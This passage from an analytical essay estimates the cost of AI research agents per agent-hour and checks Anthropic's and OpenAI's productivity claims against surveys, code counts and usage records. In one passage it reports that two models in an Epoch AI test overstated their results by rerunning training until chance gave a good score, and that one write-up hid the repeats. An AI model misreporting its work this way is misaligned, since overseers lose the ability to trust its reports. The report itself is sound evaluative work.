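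Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the score improved by only half a point, within the range of random variation. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the paper, it scored 0.78 in the original experiment, well below the best. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the best method. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they applied the idea poorly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements. Still, if the unit of work is an improvement that a developer can use in its products, the $18,000 had not yet produced one.

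Agents have since produced methods that transfer better. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude used in its research. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include costs for this work, so it can't be used to update the $22.50 figure.

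In this later study, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. Anthropic does not regard this as a direct comparison, because Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run and the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals. Much of Claude's advantage may have come from a budget for repeated experiments that the researchers didn't have.

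### Where spending bought little research

Agents can fail to find anything new even with a clear score to aim for and thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen.

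On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. The method also slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully. The price of an agent-hour doesn't include that person's time, which may cost more than the tokens. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs $25, more than an agent-hour cost in the alignment study.

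Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably encountered the human technique in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the published result, and Fable 5 didn't match it either when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye infer that coming up with ideas and implementing them are both still bottlenecks.

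Agents did even worse when they had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar inputs. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit and separate credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work on a scale from 1 to 6, as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

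They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had reviewed the literature and done all of the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 AI and policy specialists who answered a survey question on this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents failed instead through poor judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and when automated reviewers criticised the drafts, they added caveats instead of changing course.

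A larger budget would probably not have helped the agents. One spent just over a third of its API credit, or roughly $1,000, and the other spent about 40%, or roughly $1,200. Both had hours left when they first declared themselves finished, and the outcome did not change when Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by a day.

The evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software produced almost all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may well do better. The original authors did find a few minor results from the runs interesting.

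It is less clear how much these rejections matter for a developer's speedup, because Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving well-defined measures. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and says that Claude excels at this. If that is right, the alignment study is a better guide to the value of an agent-hour than the rejected papers. But agents in METR's and Epoch AI's tests were also improving a defined measure, and they achieved much less for the money. A clear score seems to help agents, but it doesn't guarantee that their results will be worth what they cost.

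### Why the cost of a result is unstable

Harder tasks generally take more steps, and doubling the steps roughly quadruples an agent's input. If each step adds 1,500 tokens, the total input rises from 1.2 million tokens for 40 steps to 4.9 million for 80. With caching, at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the input for 80 steps costs about 2.7 times as much as the input for 40. Difficulty is only loosely related to token use on any single task, since token use varies widely even between attempts to fix the same bug.

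Harder tasks cost more per attempt, and agents fail at them more often, so each success takes more attempts. The price per attempt on easy tasks will therefore underestimate the cost of a success on hard ones.

Spending more on one problem helps at first, then adds almost nothing. GPT-5.5's gains can be calculated from METR's estimates, because at the expenditure horizon the agent's gain equals what people would achieve for the same money. At a human price of $1,000 per 1%, GPT-5.5's horizon is $160, so it gained 0.16% for $160. At the two higher human prices, the gains are 0.92% after $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400. The last $7,100, about three quarters of the total, added only 0.02 percentage points.

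METR explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples from a tree. If agents can reach only some of the possible improvements, they find those quickly and then run out, while people can go on to find harder ones. The expenditure horizon is also likely to be shorter on problems that other agents have already worked on, because few improvements within an agent's reach are left. According to METR, agents also did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones in two earlier benchmarks of AI research, RE-Bench and PaperBench.

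These diminishing returns make it harder to estimate the cost of research by multiplying a price by a number of hours. Nine agents reached 0.97 on the alignment problem in 800 hours, but 8,000 hours could have added at most 0.03. To get ten times as much from ten times the labour, a developer would need ten comparable problems on which agents make good progress. Agents may also need help to avoid duplicating one another's work. In the alignment study, when the researchers didn't start each agent in a different direction, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and so made much less progress.

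*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Meanwhile, the cost of running the most advanced models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models grew larger and used more tokens to reason.

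The two trends are compatible because they concern different models. Matching last year's best performance gets cheaper, while this year's best performance costs more than last year's did. On one test of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress was accompanied by higher spending. A developer that uses small models for routine research tasks benefits from falling prices. A developer that moves its researchers to each new flagship model may pay more per agent-hour but get more work from each hour.

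Newer models can be much better than older ones at narrow tasks. Anthropic gives each of its new models the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The price of $22.50 per agent-hour is for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, so both the price and the work done in an hour have probably changed.

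### Pricing 12 million agent-hours

At $22.50 each, the 12 million agent-hours needed to double research progress at a developer with 1,000 researchers would cost about $270 million a year, or $270,000 per researcher. That is a little less than the $300,000 salary METR used to price human labour. With labour exponents from 0.7 down to 0.3, the total ranges from $185 million to $1.2 billion a year.

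This is only an illustration of the method, because the price and the number of hours rest on different assumptions. The 12 million hours come from a calculation that holds experiment compute fixed, so their price should cover only running the agents, but the $22.50 also includes training runs. A price for tokens alone would fit better, and two of the other experiments allow a rough estimate of that price.

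Kirgis and colleagues' agents used about $1,000 and $1,200 of API credit over six days, or $7 to $9 an hour. A METR run that used its full $10,000 over five days cost $83 an hour. If tokens were 10% to 30% of that total, they cost $8 to $25 an hour. The table applies these prices to the same 12 million hours.

| Source of the price | What it covers | Price per hour | Cost of 12 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
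| Kirgis and colleagues | Tokens | $7 to $9 | $84 million to $108 million |
| METR | Tokens | $8 to $25 | $96 million to $300 million |
| Wen and colleagues | Tokens and training of small models | $22.50 | $270 million |
| METR | Tokens and experiments on up to 32 chips | $83 | $1 billion |

Tokens alone might thus cost between about $80 million and $300 million. However, an hour of one run could contain more than one agent-hour, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents could delegate work to other agents. METR also noticed that agents spent money on tokens about twice as fast when they could run several experiments at once, because they spent less time waiting for results. A laboratory with plenty of spare chips may therefore spend more on tokens per agent-hour than one whose agents have to wait for chips.

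Experiments could easily cost more than the agents. In METR's runs, experiments brought the total cost to $83 an hour for work on a model that trains in under two minutes. A developer whose agents test ideas on near-frontier models would pay far more, and METR notes that testing some training methods takes millions of dollars of compute.

The largest uncertainty is still how much human work an agent-hour replaces. The calculation assumes that one agent-hour replaces one hour of a researcher's work, but none of these experiments measured that ratio. In the alignment study, agents did better in 800 agent-hours than two people did in a week, whereas the agents in the rejected papers ran for six days each without answering their questions. If it took ten agent-hours to replace one hour of a researcher's work, the same doubling would take 120 million agent-hours a year and cost $2.7 billion at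 $22.50 each.

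## Surveys and code counts: Anthropic's fourfold claim

In a March 2026 poll, the median respondent on Anthropic's research teams estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. If an agent-hour replaces one hour of a person's work and costs $22.50, as in Wen and colleagues' alignment study, the extra labour would cost Anthropic about $540 per person per day. That is less than half the $1,200 that a researcher's day costs at METR's rate of $150 an hour, so the cost of compute gives little reason to doubt the claim. The better reasons to doubt it are how Anthropic gathered its evidence and what the company found later.

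### The poll

The result first appeared in April, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean, which gives very high answers less weight than an ordinary average does, was about four. For answers of 2, 4 and 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary average is 4.7. Anthropic's later essay *When AI builds itself* reports 130 respondents and a median that was also about four, so a few extreme answers can't explain the result.

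The survey compared respondents' work with AI to their work without any AI models, on "the kinds of projects they would have been working on ...". That condition matters because Anthropic's staff also use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work thought a person would have needed four years to do it. An engineer who spent a month on this job and counted it in full would report a 48-fold speedup, although nobody would have spent four years on those fixes without AI. Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

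In an earlier survey, 16 staff members estimated the productivity gain from the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, or twice the output. The rise from twofold to fourfold may reflect a better model, but 16 people are too few to establish a trend.

Anthropic ran the smaller survey mainly to find out whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey's design. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50%", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a risk level in or out, and Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a more capable model. METR thought these features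 could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

People's estimates of their own productivity are more likely to be too high. Based on its experiments with software developers, METR doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. In its May survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew about those experiments. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high. Anthropic's fourfold figure is double the survey's 2026 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than the public did and estimated how much they produced rather than what it was worth.

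### The code

Anthropic's other evidence is a count of the code that its engineers merge into the company's shared codebase. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of this code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, since its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

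Code per engineer changed little from 2021 to 2024 and then rose steeply. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The two figures are roughly consistent. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as they did in 2024, Claude would be writing seven of every eight lines, or 87.5%. Some engineers have stopped writing code altogether, which would raise Claude's share.

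Counts like these greatly exaggerate the gain in useful work. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, programmers recorded about a billion changes in 2025 and were on course for 14 billion in 2026. Few people would conclude that programmers had become 14 times as productive. The value of a line of code can also change. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed.

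More code also takes more work to review. Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before engineers merge them. That review uses inference too, so a compute estimate that counts only the tokens needed to write the merged code would be too low.

### Doubts about the size of the gain

Greenblatt described the estimate of a 1.55-fold serial labour acceleration as a low-confidence guess. For research engineering alone, Greenblatt guessed about 1.75, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the company's overall acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the acceleration had really been fourfold, Greenblatt would have expected AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years rather than four years. Redwood Research published the objection partly to get Anthropic to disclose the exact question and how long people had spent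 answering it. Anthropic later released more information about the survey.

The poll and Greenblatt's guess may both be roughly right, because people can work four times as fast on some tasks without finishing their whole job four times as fast. A researcher who does half of the job at four times the old speed and the rest at the old speed gets 1.6 times as much done. People who have just received a new model may think first of the tasks it accelerated, and only later notice which tasks now slow them down. A company can also speed up some tasks without speeding up its research as much overall, if its slowest step is waiting for experiments.

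Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026. He estimated that coding models were producing a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The median respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey reported a doubling at around the same time.

Anthropic has become more cautious about the fourfold figure. In April it said that it took the result seriously and that the figure matched its experience of the model, but it estimated that overall AI progress had less than doubled in speed. In the later essay it wrote that the true gain in March was probably "somewhat lower", but it still considered the overall claim plausible and believed that a significant fraction of technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

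Anthropic also checked several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had not made the apparent discovery but had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit. Anthropic warns that it followed up mainly on positive claims, so its checks could reveal exaggerated contributions but would tend to miss unreported ones.

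The results matter for a compute check because a record of agent-hours alone doesn't show whether an agent had the idea or followed instructions. Both may use the same number of tokens, but a person supplied part of the work if the agent followed instructions.

Later assessments also suggest, but don't establish, a gain below fourfold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had become less confident that the pace had not doubled. Under Greenblatt's formula, a research speedup of less than twofold implies a serial labour acceleration below 3.5. A fourfold serial acceleration in March would therefore be too high, since the models available in August were better. But the 3.5 limit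 depends on Greenblatt's central estimate for the labour exponent, and at the low end of the range the limit would be about 10.

Anthropic repeated in September that it saw no sustained doubling caused by AI. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 added that the company's indicators lag and could miss very recent acceleration. Anthropic left many of those indicators out of the public version of the August report because it considers them sensitive. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated the gain from Mythos Preview, but it did not examine the survey's methods or make its own estimate. It expected Mythos 5.1 to help researchers more than Mythos Preview had.

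Anthropic's benchmark results can also be interpreted in more than one way. Its models improved at 1.9 to 4.3 times the earlier rate in the period up to Mythos Preview, depending on where the comparison begins. In April, Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by human researchers, after the people involved said that AI had given them little help. By September, the company thought the jump was probably a one-time gain, not a lasting increase in pace. METR has more recently judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the faster improvement, which makes Anthropic's explanation less certain.

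Anthropic's index of who leads its research put Claude's share at 26% in August, which suggests a smaller gain. If people did the other 74% at their usual pace, total output would be about 1.35 times as high as without Claude. The comparison is rough because Claude also helps with work that people lead and could make them much faster.

### The cost of a fourfold gain

Suppose a researcher works eight hours and completes tasks that would have taken 32 hours without AI. Agents have to do the other 24 hours of work. If each agent-hour replaces one human hour, the researcher needs three agents running throughout the working day, or one running around the clock. At $22.50 an hour, the 24 agent-hours cost $540 a day, or $135,000 over a year of 250 working days. For all 130 people in the poll, the annual cost would be about $17.5 million.

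The table applies the same price to the other claims. The two serial figures assume a parallel penalty of 0.7.

| Claim | Human hours replaced per person per day | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's 1.55-fold serial labour acceleration | 7 | $160 |
| Twofold output, the median in the Opus 4.6 survey | 8 | $180 |
| Fourfold gain on present tasks | 24 | $540 |
| Fourfold serial labour acceleration | 50 | $1,125 |
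| Eightfold code, if every line took equal labour | 56 | $1,260 |

Even the largest of these costs is only slightly more than the researcher's own day at METR's rate. The fourfold serial acceleration costs seven times as much as Greenblatt's estimate, but knowing Anthropic's spending would not be enough for an outsider to tell which is closer to the truth, because the uncertainty about how much work an agent-hour does is larger than sevenfold. If an agent-hour replaces three human hours, the $540 falls to $180. If ten agent-hours replace one human hour, it rises to $5,400.

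In one case from Anthropic's essay, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally take a person two to three days. Each hour of Claude's time therefore replaced 8 to 12 hours of human work. At that rate, agents could replace 24 human hours for between $45 and $68. Anthropic chose the case as a success, so the average is surely less favourable, but it shows that even a budget of $50 a day wouldn't strictly rule out a fourfold gain.

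Anthropic's essay gives no figure for the tokens, agent-hours or money its staff use, and neither do the assessments of AI research in its April and September system cards. This leaves nothing to compare with the $540. METR has recommended that Anthropic track its spending on the inputs to AI research, which would help if the company published the results.

The nearest public figure is for Anthropic's customers, who now spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code, according to the company's study of about 400,000 sessions. The fourfold claim implies six times as many, or 120 agent-hours per person in a five-day week. But the average user is not representative of researchers at an AI company, who can run several agents at once and leave them working overnight.

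Even if Anthropic published its spending, the figure would probably not settle the dispute. A well-funded company can afford a moderate speedup under almost any reasonable assumptions, so only very low spending would count strongly against the claim. High spending would show only that Anthropic could have bought the labour.

### An outside estimate of work per person

Outsiders can also examine what AI-assisted engineers produce, if the code is public. Epoch AI did this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. It took the median estimate for each change and added up the hours for each person on each day.

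In the second quarter of 2026, these people produced work that would have taken at least 24 hours without assistance on 8.2% of the days they contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. They produced at least 12 hours' worth on 25% of days, up from 7% in the third quarter of 2025. That share was 15% when the project began in the spring of 2025, but the 15% figure comes from only 101 days of contributions.

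A person whose output quadruples should finish in an eight-hour day what would take about 32 hours unassisted. The Codex contributors rarely did that much, and on three quarters of their days the work was estimated at less than 12 unassisted hours. The study counts only code in one repository, so these low estimates don't necessarily mean that a typical gain is much smaller than fourfold. The contributors appear in the data on an average of about 21 days each over roughly 11 weeks, less than half of the working days, so they probably did a good deal of other work that Epoch AI couldn't see.

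For the code it does count, the study probably overstates the time AI saved. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less, or built it differently, rather than writing the same code by hand. If the output of an eight-hour day would take 24 hours to reproduce, that doesn't mean AI saved 16 hours. Longer or more complex changes also aren't necessarily more valuable.

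The AI judges also disagreed about how long the work would take. On the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The judges agreed closely on which changes were larger, so the increase over time is more reliable than the number of hours on any given day. METR had found that similar AI estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of human ones, but its judges read full records of agents' work, whereas Epoch AI's saw only the changes and their descriptions.

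The exceptional days would also have been affordable. If an engineer worked eight hours and agents produced the rest of 24 hours' worth of output, the agents would have replaced 16 hours of work. At $22.50 an hour, that would cost $360, well below the $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher was using by September.

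## Usage records: what OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI publishes the value of the inference its researchers use and the number of hours their agents run, while Anthropic publishes neither. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day at API prices. At $22.50 an agent-hour, that would pay for more than four times the 24 agent-hours a day needed for a fourfold gain. But it is hard to estimate total spending from a median, or how much research the agents did from the hours they ran.

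### The two disclosures

OpenAI reported in September that its median researcher spent more than $600 a day on agents in mid-August, while the researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Until June, agents across the research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays (24.8 agent-hours) per human workday.

Usage had grown by the November report. Besides the $2,400 median, The Rundown AI lists an average of 5.7 agent-workdays (45.6 agent-hours) per researcher per day in October. This average had increased elevenfold, so it must have started at about half an agent-workday. More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

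The top of the October range is less clear. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, reports that "top researchers" had daily bills of up to $23,000, which could be either the 90th percentile or the maximum. The 90th percentile seems more likely, because $23,000 is about ten times the October median, and the 90th percentile in August was about twelve times the median. A maximum of $23,000 would also be surprisingly low, since one OpenAI engineer had already averaged about $43,000 a day for a month. Still, calculations that treat $23,000 as the 90th percentile are provisional.

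### Who and what the figures cover

OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. Calculating a total from an average per researcher therefore requires the whole organisation's headcount, and counting only scientists would make the total too low. The broad definition could also lower the median if managers and support staff use agents less than scientists do.

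The September figures miss some use of coding agents because researchers' tools change quickly, so the true amounts are probably somewhat higher. Ordinary chatbot use would add very little, since Codex accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI employees generate each week, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI research shows agents handling 8 hour tasks as Codex adoption soars*. Automated systems that call a model without an employee starting a session could add more. For example, a training run in which one model grades another's answers uses inference that may not appear in anyone's daily total.

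The 99.8% figure comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI*, which OpenAI published earlier in 2026 and which also contains data on running time. According to NeuronFeed, the company's heaviest users were generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running many tasks in parallel, equivalent to more than two and a half agents running continuously. By October, the average across the research organisation had reached three quarters of that level.

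OpenAI produced all of these numbers itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that OpenAI is measuring the success of a product it sells. High internal usage is good advertising, which gives OpenAI a reason to choose flattering measures. A token count would be harder to exaggerate than a productivity survey, but outsiders can't audit either.

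### Usage that doubles every month

In late March the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of inference a day, according to the investor Tunguz. By July the median was $162, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026). It rose about 170-fold from late March to October, equivalent to doubling about every four weeks.

Emberson reached a similar result in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* using breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at certain dates. Epoch AI published the analysis in its *Data Insights* series on 5 October, six weeks before OpenAI published its October median. Monthly doubling from $600 in mid-August predicts $2,400 in mid-October, the figure OpenAI later reported.

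Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that median usage stayed at roughly $150 to $165 into July and then climbed steeply. He guessed that it climbed because researchers had gained access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase came from Astra's higher price per token. In the same weeks, OpenAI had to shift training compute from one class of model to others because of new security rules, so mid-August may not have been a typical period.

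Price changes can't explain the earlier growth, because use measured in tokens also rose. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the research department's median use in output tokens was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Use grew faster in research than in any other department. It rose 32-fold in customer support, the next fastest, and 27-fold in engineering.

A compute check therefore has to use figures from the same month as the claim. Applying August's usage to a claim made in October would understate the available labour by a factor of four in dollars and almost two in agent-hours. The trend also can't continue for very long, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to nearly $10 million per researcher per day.

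### From a median to a total bill

OpenAI's total usage is the mean usage per researcher multiplied by the number of researchers. Using the median instead would give the wrong total, because OpenAI's percentiles rule out the median and mean being equal.

For every 100 researchers in mid-August, 50 used less than the median of $600 a day, 40 used between $600 and $7,000, and ten used more than $7,000. The lowest possible total is $94,000 a day, or $940 per person, if the bottom 50 used nothing, the next 40 used exactly $600 each and the top ten used exactly $7,000 each. Multiplying the median by 100 gives only $60,000.

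The true mean was probably well above $940, since few of the people in each group would have been at the very bottom of its range. A lognormal distribution gives a more realistic estimate. In this distribution the logarithm of spending follows a bell curve, so most people spend modestly and a few spend a great deal. Its spread, σ, follows from the two published percentiles:

σ = ln(7,000 / 600) / 1.28 = 1.92

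mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = $600 × 6.3 ≈ $3,800

The 1.28 is the number of standard deviations between the median and the 90th percentile of a bell curve. Under this fit, the top 10% of researchers by spending account for almost three quarters of the total, and the top 1% for about a third.

This concentration makes the estimate fragile, because OpenAI's figures don't show how usage is spread within the top tenth. The fitted curve implies that one researcher in a thousand uses more than $220,000 a day, which may never have happened. If nobody used more than $50,000 a day, the mean would fall to about $3,000. A distribution with more extreme users would push it above $3,800. The $940 figure is a minimum whatever the shape of the curve, as long as OpenAI's percentiles are correct.

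The table repeats the calculation for October, treating $23,000 as the 90th percentile. It assumes 250 working days a year.

| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median use per day | $600 | $2,400 |
| Lowest possible mean | $940 | $3,260 |
| Mean with a lognormal fit | $3,800 | $11,400 |
| Agent-hours per researcher per day | 24.8 | 45.6 |
| Price per agent-hour | $38 to $150 | $71 to $250 |
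| Annual bill per 1,000 researchers | $235 million to $940 million | $815 million to $2.8 billion |

If the $23,000 is instead a maximum, only the October median gives a lower bound on the mean. Half of the researchers used at least $2,400 a day, so the mean was at least $1,200 a day and the annual bill was at least $300 million per 1,000 researchers. All the annual bills would be 46% higher if OpenAI's daily figures are averages that include weekends, because they would then apply to 365 days a year instead of 250.

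All of these bills are at list prices, and OpenAI's actual cost may be much lower.

### What an agent-hour costs at OpenAI

The running-time figures are averages, because OpenAI divided the agents' total time by the total time people worked. The price per agent-hour must therefore be an average bill divided by an average number of hours, which gives at least $38 and perhaps $150. Dividing the August median bill by 24.8 hours instead gives $24, which is only coincidentally close to the $22.50 from Wen and colleagues' alignment study.

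Doubling research progress at a developer with 1,000 researchers would take 12 million agent-hours. At the August prices, those hours would cost between about $460 million and $1.8 billion, compared with $270 million at $22.50 per agent-hour. OpenAI's agent-hours also cost more than the $7 to $25 in tokens per agent-hour that experiments by METR and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest.

OpenAI's researchers may use more expensive models than those experiments did, or pay for faster output. Their agents may also use more tokens per hour, particularly if they rarely have to wait for chips. Some of the difference could be an error in the comparison, since the price per hour would look too high if OpenAI's records included a tool's tokens but missed some of its running time. The same explanations could account for the increase between August and October, and OpenAI has published nothing that distinguishes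 between them.

For a rough comparison, Peter Steinberger, who works at OpenAI, used $1.3 million worth of tokens in 30 days by running about 100 copies of Codex at once on an open-source project, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill*. If all 100 copies ran day and night, each agent-hour cost about $18. If they ran half the time, each cost about $36, close to the minimum for OpenAI's researchers in August.

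The bill covered 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request. The average price was only about $2.16 per million tokens, so heavy use of cached input probably reduced the cost. Steinberger was building software, not doing AI research, but the case shows that one person can use far more than $23,000 worth of tokens a day.

### Agents compared with salaries

In November, OpenAI compared its agent usage with the cost of human labour. METR's rate of $150 an hour, or $1,200 a day, allows a similar comparison. At that rate, the median researcher's agents cost half as much as the researcher in August and twice as much in October. Mean agent spending per researcher was at least 2.7 times a day's pay in October if $23,000 is the 90th percentile. OpenAI may well pay its researchers more than METR's rate, which would make these ratios smaller.

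Spending more on agents than on salaries doesn't mean that agents do more of the work. The Rundown AI describes a survey in the November report that gives some idea of how much researchers value agents. The median answer among the 101 respondents was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

If 60 people with agents would get as much done as the full team of 100 would without them, the parallel labour acceleration is about 1.7. Someone who believed that agents had quadrupled the team's output should have been willing to give up 75% of its staff.

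This hypothetical trade also gives a rough estimate of how much human work an agent-hour replaces. For 60 people to do the work of 100, agents must supply each of them with an extra two thirds of an eight-hour workday, or 5.3 human hours. The average researcher's agents ran for 45.6 hours a day in October. On these figures, replacing one hour of human work took about 8.5 agent-hours, or about seven minutes of human work per agent-hour.

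At list prices, agents would be an expensive substitute for staff. Dividing a mean of $3,260 a day by 5.3 hours gives about $610 for each human hour replaced, or four times METR's rate. The median alone implies a mean of at least $1,200 a day, and even that gives about $225 an hour.

Several things could explain this. OpenAI's real costs are probably below list price. The respondents may also have been reluctant to lose colleagues whose judgement and ideas agents can't replace, in which case 40% understates how much ordinary labour the agents supply. And researchers who don't pay for their own tokens have little reason to use fewer. 凤凰网 reports that some companies ranked employees by AI use earlier in 2026, which encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible with little regard for the results. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's researchers do this, but we can't rule it out from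 their usage figures.

### Hours run and work done

Success rates measure more directly what the agents achieve. The Rundown AI reports that in October the agents completed without human intervention 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

If each attempt takes as long as before, doubling the success rate lets agents finish twice as many tasks in the same running time. But a researcher can't always rerun a failed task until it succeeds, because some tasks are beyond the agent and a person has to do them.

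Some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate rather than from better models. OpenAI's researchers delegated a different mix of tasks in October than in March, and they may have learned which ones to keep for themselves. Success varies widely by type of work. In Udinmwen's article, agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. An organisation could therefore raise its overall success rate just by delegating more checks on training runs.

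In the September report, OpenAI used a separate AI classifier to judge whether agent sessions had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If unclear sessions tend to be failures, the published success rates are too high.

People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before the September report. OpenAI's figures don't show whether an intervention was a one-line correction or an hour of debugging. Either way, counting all of such a task as agent labour would overstate the agents' contribution.

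#### Waiting and subagents

Agents can also run for hours while doing very little. Monitoring training runs was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. An agent that checks a run every ten minutes for a day, taking one minute each time, is active for 2.4 hours but logs 24 hours if the clock keeps running between checks. Tokens are the better measure here, because a waiting agent uses almost none.

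Counting subagents also inflates the total. An agent can start other agents to work on parts of its task, and eWeek notes that OpenAI's figure includes their running time. If an agent starts five subagents to search a codebase and waits ten minutes for their results, the six together may log an hour. A person might have needed an hour for the same search, or might have gone straight to the right file.

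Tunguz suggests picturing the August figure as an agent working around the clock. The agent works three eight-hour shifts to its user's one, so a threefold gain might come only from longer hours. This fairly describes the average but not most researchers, because usage is so uneven that many people must run agents for much less than 24 hours a day while a few run dozens.

#### The inference spent on monitoring

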